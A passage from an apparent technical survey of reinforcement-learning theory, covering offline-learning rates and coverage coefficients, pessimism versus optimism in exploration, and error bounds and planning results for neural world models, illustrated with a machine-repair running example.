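The bound for variance-reduced Q-learning has a second term, S·C/((1−γ)⁴ε), which is ten times the first at the running example's tolerance of 1. For fixed-length tasks with time-dependent dynamics, the rate of Li and colleagues is H⁴S·C/ε². An earlier method reached the same rate only with datasets larger than on the order of H⁹S·C samples, which is 10¹¹ for 10 steps and 100 states even if C is 1.

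Chen and colleagues point out that the offline rate can be lower than SA/((1−γ)³ε²), the rate with a generative model. If C is close to 1, the factor A disappears, and the recorded behaviour is so close to the optimal policy that imitating it may be enough. But the offline guarantee covers only the average gap over the given starting distribution, while the earlier guarantees cover every starting state.

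The coefficient C can be misleadingly high when the data are evenly spread. In the running example, with equal samples of all 400 pairs, C is 4 if the optimal policy visits all states equally often, but almost 400 if it soon settles in one state. The chain of inequalities still gives the same bound in both cases, because all penalties are equal. Li and colleagues correct this by replacing d⋆ with 1/S wherever d⋆ is larger. With equal samples, this clipped coefficient is at most A, so S·C becomes SA and the rate matches the one for a generative model.

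No method can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues prove this for the clipped coefficient, and Chen and colleagues prove it for the ordinary one. In Chen and colleagues' environments, every state but one gives a reward of 1 and has two actions. One action stays in the state with probability slightly above γ, and the other with probability slightly below γ. Only a share 1/C of the data comes from these states, so each action in each state has about N/(2SC) samples. As in the earlier lower bound, telling the two actions apart takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, and multiplying by S·C gives the rate. Because the gap is now an average over starting states, a policy can be wrong in a few of them and still be near-optimal. The proof therefore uses a family of environments in which the best actions of any two differ in at least an eighth of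 the states, so no policy is near-optimal in both.

The constants again matter more than the rate in a small environment. The sample size required by Chen and colleagues' proof includes a factor of 140² = 19,600, multiplied by an unspecified constant and a logarithm. If C and the unspecified constant are both 1, the running example needs about 68 billion samples, compared with 127 million for the cruder penalty. The cruder bound grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the horizon, so the comparison reverses in larger problems.

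### What pessimism cannot repair

Suppose the machine's records contain no repairs. Repairing a worn machine then has a penalised value of zero, so the pessimistic owner keeps running the machine forever. The value gap is 1.43 however long the records are. The coefficient C is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that no method can then reliably find improvements without further assumptions. The records would look the same if repairs never succeeded, and an owner who kept trying them would then earn nothing.

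Pessimism still gives a guarantee here, because the chain of inequalities also holds with any other policy in place of π⋆. The learned policy therefore falls short of any given policy by at most the penalties along that policy's path. With enough data, it is almost as good as the best policy that the data cover.

The penalties also measure only sampling error. If repairs now succeed less often than when the records were made, adding old records shrinks the penalty without making the estimate more accurate.

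For long-run average reward, it is not enough for the data to cover the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run, although this is the natural way to define coverage. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) shows this with a two-state example. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. In each state, one action always stays and the other sometimes leaves.

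Suppose the leaving action succeeds with probability 1/10,000 in the good state and 1/10 in the bad state, and the data contain 10,000 samples of each action in the good state and ten of each in the bad state. With probability 0.13, the data contain no departure from either state, so the two actions in each state look identical. An agent that guesses then has a one in four chance of choosing both the action that can leave the good state and the action that never leaves the bad one. If it does, it will eventually get stuck in the bad state and earn an average reward of 0 instead of 1.

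More data from the good state would reveal this particular danger, but for any amount of data, some environment has an even rarer departure. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the good state would lose only 0.009 in this way, because the departure usually happens too late to matter. Without discounting, the agent also needs to have learned how to return to the good state.

Zurek and colleagues show how much additional data is enough. Let μ(s) be the long-run share of time that the optimal policy spends in state s, and let T be the policy's hitting radius. This is the average number of steps it takes to reach a central state from the worst starting state, with the central state chosen to make T as small as possible. For the machine that wears out, the central state is "healthy" and T is 5. If every pair (s, π⋆(s)) has at least mμ(s) samples plus a number of order T², the average reward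 falls short by at most the order of

√(S × span/m),

up to logarithms. Here m is an effective dataset size, and the span is that of the optimal policy's bias. The condition includes these additional samples even for states that the optimal policy only passes through, where μ(s) is zero. Apart from logarithms, their number doesn't grow with m, so the shortfall can become arbitrarily small with a limited amount of such data. A lower bound in the same paper shows that a number of order T is too small, which leaves a factor of about T unsettled.

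Earlier work on this problem measured difficulty by the slowest or worst-behaved policy in the environment, and its algorithms needed to know the coverage in advance. Zurek and colleagues' method works without knowing the coverage. It plans with a discount factor whose effective horizon equals the total number of samples, which may be in the millions. The earlier variance-based penalty would be useless at such a horizon because its second term is proportional to 1/(1−γ). The method instead uses the range of the values, which stays small when the agent can recover from bad states.

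With this change, an action can look worse when the value of a possible next state rises, and value iteration may then fail to converge. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 times the range, and the best next state appears in 1% of the samples. Raising that state's value by 1 raises the average by 0.01 but the penalty by 0.02. To solve this, Zurek and colleagues cap the highest values at a level that at least 2% of the samples reach, then compute the average and the penalty from the capped values.

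### Agents that collect their own data

An agent that can still act can collect the samples missing from its data. To do this, it should favor actions whose values are uncertain instead of penalizing them.

Kearns and Singh designed the first algorithm with a guarantee of this kind for an agent that learns from one unbroken run of experience. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. A state counts as known only once the agent has tried every action there often enough for the estimates to be reliable.

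1. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. In a known state, it considers two plans. One earns as much as possible without leaving the known states. The other has the highest probability of reaching an unknown state within the horizon.
3. If the first plan is nearly optimal, the agent stops learning and returns it. Otherwise it follows the second.

Either the best plan within the known states comes within ε of the optimum, or the second plan has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state. If the first plan falls short by more than ε, the optimal policy must get its advantage from unknown states. In the running example, reaching one can add at most 10 to the value, so the optimal policy must reach one with probability at least about ε/10. The second plan reaches one at least as often. Each visit adds a sample, and every state becomes known after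 finitely many samples.

Kearns and Singh guarantee a good policy only from the state where learning stops, because the first rewards in a discounted task are weighted most heavily, and later rewards cannot make up for early mistakes.

R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, achieves the same with a single plan. The agent assumes that every undersampled pair leads to the maximum reward forever, which is worth 10 in the running example, and solves the resulting model. If the plan leads to an undersampled pair, the agent gains a needed sample. If the plan is unlikely to reach one, the agent relies only on accurate estimates, and the plan is nearly optimal. If each pair needs m samples, the agent can try undersampled pairs at most 400m times in the running example.

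This approach is called optimism. Later algorithms replace the sharp threshold with a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Chen and colleagues describe Hoeffding-style and variance-based bonuses, which are essentially the penalties of offline learning with the sign reversed.

The sign changes because it determines which policy's path appears in the bound. If the agent adds b(s, a) instead of subtracting it, the planner's values are never below the true optimal values. The chain of inequalities in the proof then bounds the gap by twice the discounted sum of the bonuses along the path of the learned policy π̂ instead of π⋆.

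| | Fixed data | Data the agent collects |
|---|---|---|
| Error bar | subtracted | added |
| Planner's values | at most the true value of π̂ | at least the optimal value |
| Gap is small if the data are plentiful along | the path of π⋆ | the path of π̂ |

The second bound allows a large gap only if π̂ often visits poorly sampled pairs. An agent that keeps acting samples those pairs by following π̂, which lowers the bound. With a fixed dataset, no new samples arrive, so an optimistic agent would keep choosing the least tested actions. Pessimism would be equally unsuitable for exploration, because a pessimistic agent avoids an action that failed in its first few trials and never learns whether that action was good.

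The two repair methods show how each rule can lose value. If the new method succeeds only 10% of the time, an optimistic owner would keep using it for about 170 attempts before its upper limit fell below the old method's, and each attempt lowers the value by 0.32. If the new method instead worked half the time, the optimistic owner would soon discover this and raise the value of a worn machine from 6.43 to 8.18, while a pessimistic owner with two recorded attempts would stay with the old method.

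An agent can also explore before anyone has decided on the rewards. It then has to cover every policy that some reward function could make optimal. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, this reward-free exploration requires an additional factor of S in the number of samples. The agent can then plan for any reward function without collecting more data.

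## Large state spaces and neural world models

The guarantees so far rely on repeated samples of the same state-action pairs. If the state is a camera image or a text, an agent hardly ever meets the same state twice, so it has no samples of most pairs and usually only one of the rest. Such an agent usually replaces counts with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. The network also makes predictions for states that are not in its training data. The agent then uses the model to search for good actions, or trains a policy on trajectories the model generates.

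### What replaces the number of states

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model's predictions however many states there are. Suppose each prediction is either right or wrong, and training selects the best of M candidate models. By a union bound, with probability at least 1−δ, all M candidates' error rates measured on n samples are within √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) of their true error rates. This bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates rather than on the number of states.

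For neural networks, this logarithm is enormous. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retrained LeWorldModel, a world model with about 18 million parameters that is used for planning from images. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, ln M is about 400 million, and the bound requires 20 billion samples to get within 0.1 of the true error rate. Singh trained on only about 780,000 short clips, yet the prediction loss was almost the same on held-out clips as on the training clips. Counting candidates doesn't explain why networks generalise this well. Once a network is trained, 185 independent fresh samples are enough to measure its error rate to within 0.1 at δ = 0.05, however many candidates there were.

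Methods that learn values directly need a function class that contains more than the true value function. Fitted Q-evaluation, for example, estimates the value of a policy π by repeated regression. Each round fits a function to r + γf(s′, π(s′)), where f is the function from the previous round. The class must therefore contain the correct target of every round as well as Q^π, a condition called Bellman completeness. Enlarging the class can break this condition, because each new function adds a target that the class must also contain. A table can represent every function of state and action, so it always meets the condition. Jiang and Xie accordingly treat tabular certainty equivalence as a special case of these methods.

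### Smooth dynamics

A model of a moving robot may predict every position to within a millimetre and never be exactly right. If the movement is deterministic, the L1 distance between the true and predicted distributions is then 2, its maximum, and the simulation lemma gives no useful bound. A useful bound has to account for nearby positions usually having similar consequences. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance x moves its output by at most Lx.

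In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove a simulation bound for deterministic environments of this kind. Let ε_dyn be the largest distance between a true and a predicted next state, and ε_R the largest reward error. The dynamics, the reward and the policy have Lipschitz constants L, L_r and L_π. One can derive the bound by following two copies of the agent from the same starting state, one in the environment and one in the model.

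1. Let e_t be the distance between the copies after t steps. Their actions then differ by at most L_π e_t, so state and action together differ by at most (1+L_π)e_t.
2. The dynamics multiply this difference by at most L, and the model adds its own error. Hence e_{t+1} ≤ K e_t + ε_dyn, where K = L(1+L_π).
3. Repeating this from e₀ = 0 gives e_t ≤ ε_dyn(1 + K + … + K^(t−1)).
4. The rewards at step t differ by at most ε_R + L_r(1+L_π)e_t. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps gives

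|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε_dyn / ((1−γ)(1−γK)).

The sum converges only if γK = γL(1+L_π) is below 1. If γ = 0.9 and L_r(1+L_π) = 1, the factor in front of ε_dyn is 32 for K = 0.8, 90 for K = 1 and 900 for K = 1.1. The value for K = 1 equals the simulation lemma's factor for misplaced probability.

If γK is 1 or more, the distance between the copies can grow at least as fast as discounting reduces its effect, so the bound is infinite. Timor and colleagues leave this case open. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two copies' rewards can't differ by more than 1, so the total error still has a finite bound. For γ = 0.9, K = 1.2, ε_dyn = 0.001 and known rewards, the bound on the reward difference reaches 1 at step 30, and the total error is at most 0.94. With a model ten times as accurate, the bound on the reward difference reaches 1 at step 42, and the total error is at most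 0.27. In unstable environments, the bound on total error therefore shrinks less than proportionally as the model's prediction error falls.

Many policies aren't smooth either. A greedy policy with a finite set of actions switches abruptly between them, so two almost identical states can lead to different actions and different futures. L_π is then infinite and the Lipschitz bound doesn't apply.

Timor and colleagues tested their bound on 525 combinations of environment, policy and faulty model, and it held in all of them. The actual error reached as much as 99.9% of the bound. The median ratio of the bound to the actual error was 29 in control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and 286 in artificial environments. The bound is therefore nearly tight in the worst cases but a poor estimate of the error in typical ones.

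They also use the bound to divide a budget between transition samples and reward samples, which may be expensive if people have to supply them. The theory has no realistic formula for how a network's error shrinks with data, so they assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples and take the exponents from experiments. If the two exponents are equal, the best division spends on each type of sample in proportion to its share of the total error bound.

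### Why a small average error is not enough

The Lipschitz bound uses the model's largest error, but training minimises the average error over the data, which can be small even when the value gap is large. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 at every step, which is worth 5 for γ = 0.9. A shortcut earns 0 and leads to a state that gives 0 forever, but the model predicts that it leads to a state that gives 1 forever. If the shortcut makes up one sample in a thousand and the model is right about everything else, the model misplaces only 0.1% of the probability on average. But the shortcut's value under the model is 9, so the agent takes it and gets 0 instead of 5.

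An average error bounds the error in a policy's value only if the data cover what the policy does. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives a bound of this kind. In terms of the coverage ratios from the previous section, it is

|value error| ≤ (γC/(1−γ)²) × average misplaced probability,

where C is the policy's largest ratio. In the example, only the shortcut's ratio matters because the model is right everywhere else. The policy takes the shortcut in its first step, which makes up 10% of its discounted visits, so the ratio is 100. The bound is 90 × 100 × 0.001 = 9, exactly the difference between the predicted value of 9 and the true value of 0.

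This error might never harm an agent that acted at random. Planning makes it harmful because the planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. The planner in *HaM-World*, for example, runs six rounds of search before every action. In each round it draws 128 action sequences and keeps the best ones, then draws the next round's sequences near them, for a total of at least 768. If the model overrates 1% of all sequences enough to make them look better than the rest, 768 independent draws include at least one of them with probability 0.9996. A more thorough search is even more likely to find one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* calls this simulator exploitation. More data of the same kind may not fix it, since the data may still contain almost no samples of the actions that the model overrates.

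### Training a model for its effect on value

Prediction errors matter only to the extent that they change the average value of the next state, an error written (P − P̂)V. Value-aware model learning therefore trains the model to make that error small instead of predicting every detail. If a television in the agent's room shows static, a network trained to predict images may use much of its capacity on the static, which a network trained on values can leave out.

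*Predict the Reward, Not the World* gives an example in which ordinary training always leads to the wrong choice. An agent has to choose between two programs. Each program's log contains one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits. The better program succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its irrelevant bits is 1 with probability 0.1. For the worse program, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The model has one adjustable probability per program, which it applies to all eleven bits. Fitted to whole logs, it estimates 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one, so the agent chooses the worse one. Fitting the same model only to the success bit leads to the right choice.

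The difficulty with value-aware training is that V changes with the policy. If two states are both worth 5 under the current policy, a model can predict one in place of the other without increasing its training loss. If a better policy raises the value of one state to 8, the same mistake causes an error of 3, and the agent may never find the better policy because its model doesn't distinguish the states.

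Policy-aware simulator learning addresses this by looking for the model whose largest value error over all policies is as small as possible, as in a game between the model and an opponent who picks the policy. Finding the worst policy takes too much computation, so the practical version replaces the opponent with a critic, a second network trained to tell real next states from predicted ones, and trains the model to make predictions the critic can't tell apart from real states. This is easier to train, but the critic checks every transition in the data, whether or not a planner would exploit it, and the guarantee again depends on coverage.

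To improve coverage, the paper proposes sending an agent into the real environment with the model's one-step error as its reward. The agent learns to go where the model is wrong and collects data there. The paper proves that no policy's value error exceeds γL_v times the largest discounted sum of one-step errors that any policy can collect, where L_v is a Lipschitz constant for the predicted values. It calls this a duality, but it is only an upper bound, and a policy can collect large errors that have no effect on value. The one-step error is a distance between states, so a model that ignores the static on the television has a large error there, and the agent may learn to watch it. In continuous-control experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for planning.

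A more radical approach is to predict only the decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* trains a language model on 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs to choose the one that would score higher when run. The trained model chose correctly on 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs, while general-purpose language models that reasoned about the programs reached 53–62%. Those models weren't trained on the 5,000 results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from predicting the decision directly. The trained selector is also useful only for the decision it was trained to make, whereas an accurate model of the transitions can be reused when the rewards change.

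### Measured prediction error and planning success

Singh tested whether models with lower prediction error lead to better plans. In the TwoRoom task, a point has to move to a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared the released LeWorldModel with two retrained versions, one trained before and one after corrections to the training pipeline. The planner optimised 25 steps at a time and carried out all of them before planning again. It judged a plan by how close the predicted final state was to the goal. Each goal was a position from a recorded trajectory, either 25 or 100 frames after the starting position.

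The table gives the share of 50 goals reached. One-step error is relative to predicting that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, before corrections | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Retrained, after corrections | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
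| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose as prediction error fell for near goals, but for distant goals the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. The most accurate model did better than the released one there, though the difference could be due to chance. With 50 steps allowed, the planner ended farther from the goal on average with either of the more accurate models than random actions did, because it moved too far. Singh suggests that a more accurate model makes the planner commit to extreme actions, but did not test this.

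The result is consistent with the simulation lemma, which limits how much harm errors can do but doesn't imply that a smaller average error gives a better plan. The distant goals were also beyond the 25 steps that the planner simulated, so success depended heavily on whether getting closer to the goal within those steps predicted reaching it later. The evidence that accuracy itself did harm is weak. Singh trained each version only once, and the least accurate model used one frame of context while the others used three, which could also explain the difference.

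*HaM-World* instead varied only the planning depth, the number of steps that the planner looks ahead, after training on four simulated control tasks with a depth of 6. The prediction error in the table is the squared error of the model's internal state after 20 steps without new observations.

| Task | Return at depth 6 | Best depth | Return at best depth | Return at depth 20 | Prediction error after 20 steps |
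|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 7.3 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | 9.5 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | 14.1 |

The best depth was between 6 and 14, although the discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100. This agrees with the theory of shorter planning horizons. The size of the prediction error doesn't explain how much return each task loses. At depth 20, Finger lost 86% of its return and Reacher only 16%, even though Reacher had the larger prediction error. Model error may also not be the only cause, because a sequence of 20 actions is harder to optimise than one of 6, and the planner had the same number of candidates for both.

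A second test in the same paper measured how prediction errors affect choices. In 600 situations, HaM-World and an earlier world model, TD-MPC2, ranked the same 64 action sequences, and a simulator determined which was best. HaM-World's average error in predicted reward was 0.19, and it picked the best sequence 33% of the time. TD-MPC2's average error was 0.61, and it picked the best sequence 15% of the time. In both studies, the more accurate model led to better choices over short distances.

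### How much lookahead a task needs

Deep reinforcement learning often succeeds in environments where the worst-case theory would require an impossible amount of data. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, propose that many of these tasks need little lookahead. They call their measure of lookahead the "effective horizon", but that name is also used for a different quantity, 1/(1−γ), so "lookahead horizon" is clearer.

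They define it through a simple algorithm for deterministic tasks of T steps. To choose an action, the algorithm

1. tries every possible sequence of k actions;
2. continues each sequence m times with random actions until the task ends, and averages the total rewards;
3. picks the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

The algorithm then moves on to the next step of the task. With A actions, it uses T²A^k m steps of experience in total, which equals T²A^H, where H = k + log_A m. The lookahead horizon is the smallest H for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy with probability at least one half.

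If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one earns 0, H is close to 1, apart from logarithmic terms. H stays close to 1 even if all the rewards arrive at the end of the task, because the random continuations still show which first action is better. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. The formula then gives about 180 million steps of experience, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. Two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

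Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic tasks from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, which are standard collections of games and puzzles. In 104 of them, the best action in every state was the one with the highest value if all later actions were random. PPO solved 77% of those 104 tasks and 29% of the other 51.

They then compared several bounds with the amount of experience the algorithms actually needed. The table gives rank correlations over the tasks each algorithm solved, and the factor by which the typical bound differed from PPO's result.

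| Bound | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical factor for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about TA^T/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion |
| Systematic exploration, SAT | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Rewards within a limited window only | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| Lookahead horizon, T²A^H | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

The bound SAT contains the number of states S, as the tabular guarantees do. Its size was about right, but it hardly predicted which tasks were harder. The lookahead horizon predicted relative difficulty about as well as one algorithm's results predicted the other's (a correlation of 0.77). It was worse at predicting how much reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress, would speed up learning, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The limited-window bound did better for DQN, at 0.70.

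An engineer can't use the lookahead horizon to predict whether a new task will be easy, because calculating it requires the complete table. The horizon also doesn't account for generalisation between similar states. In 2024, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, with Banghua Zhu, extended the idea to stochastic environments. Their algorithm explores at random and then applies a few rounds of fitted Q-iteration, a regression method like the one described above. The bound on how many samples it needs depends on the lookahead horizon and on how well the regression generalises to new data of the same kind. Neural networks often generalise well to such data.

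### Which tabular results still apply

Some tabular results hold for any model, including a neural network. The three-bracket decomposition needs only an accurate planner. The exact error formula also still holds, but nobody can compute its one-step errors for states outside the data. Trial runs in the real environment avoid this problem, although they measure only the policy's value, not the value gap. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, 185 independent runs measure the value of a finished policy from a given starting distribution to within 1 with probability at least 0.95, whatever the size of the state space.

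The minimax lower bounds also still apply, and they grow in proportion to the number of states, so no method can guarantee a small gap in every environment whose states are images. When learning from images succeeds, the environment must have helpful structure, such as smooth dynamics or a short lookahead horizon.

Other results help explain the behavior of neural world models but do not give reliable numbers for them. The effective horizon explains why small errors grow over many steps, and the two-term bound explains why there is a best planning depth.

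The tabular sample sizes don't carry over to neural networks. Their proofs need independent samples of every state-action pair, and the sharpest proofs, such as those that make one state absorbing, also need a separate estimate for each pair. In a neural network, every sample affects the same parameters and can change the predictions for every state. Pessimism loses its guarantee for a similar reason. A common substitute for counts is to train several networks and penalise actions on which their predictions disagree, but networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.
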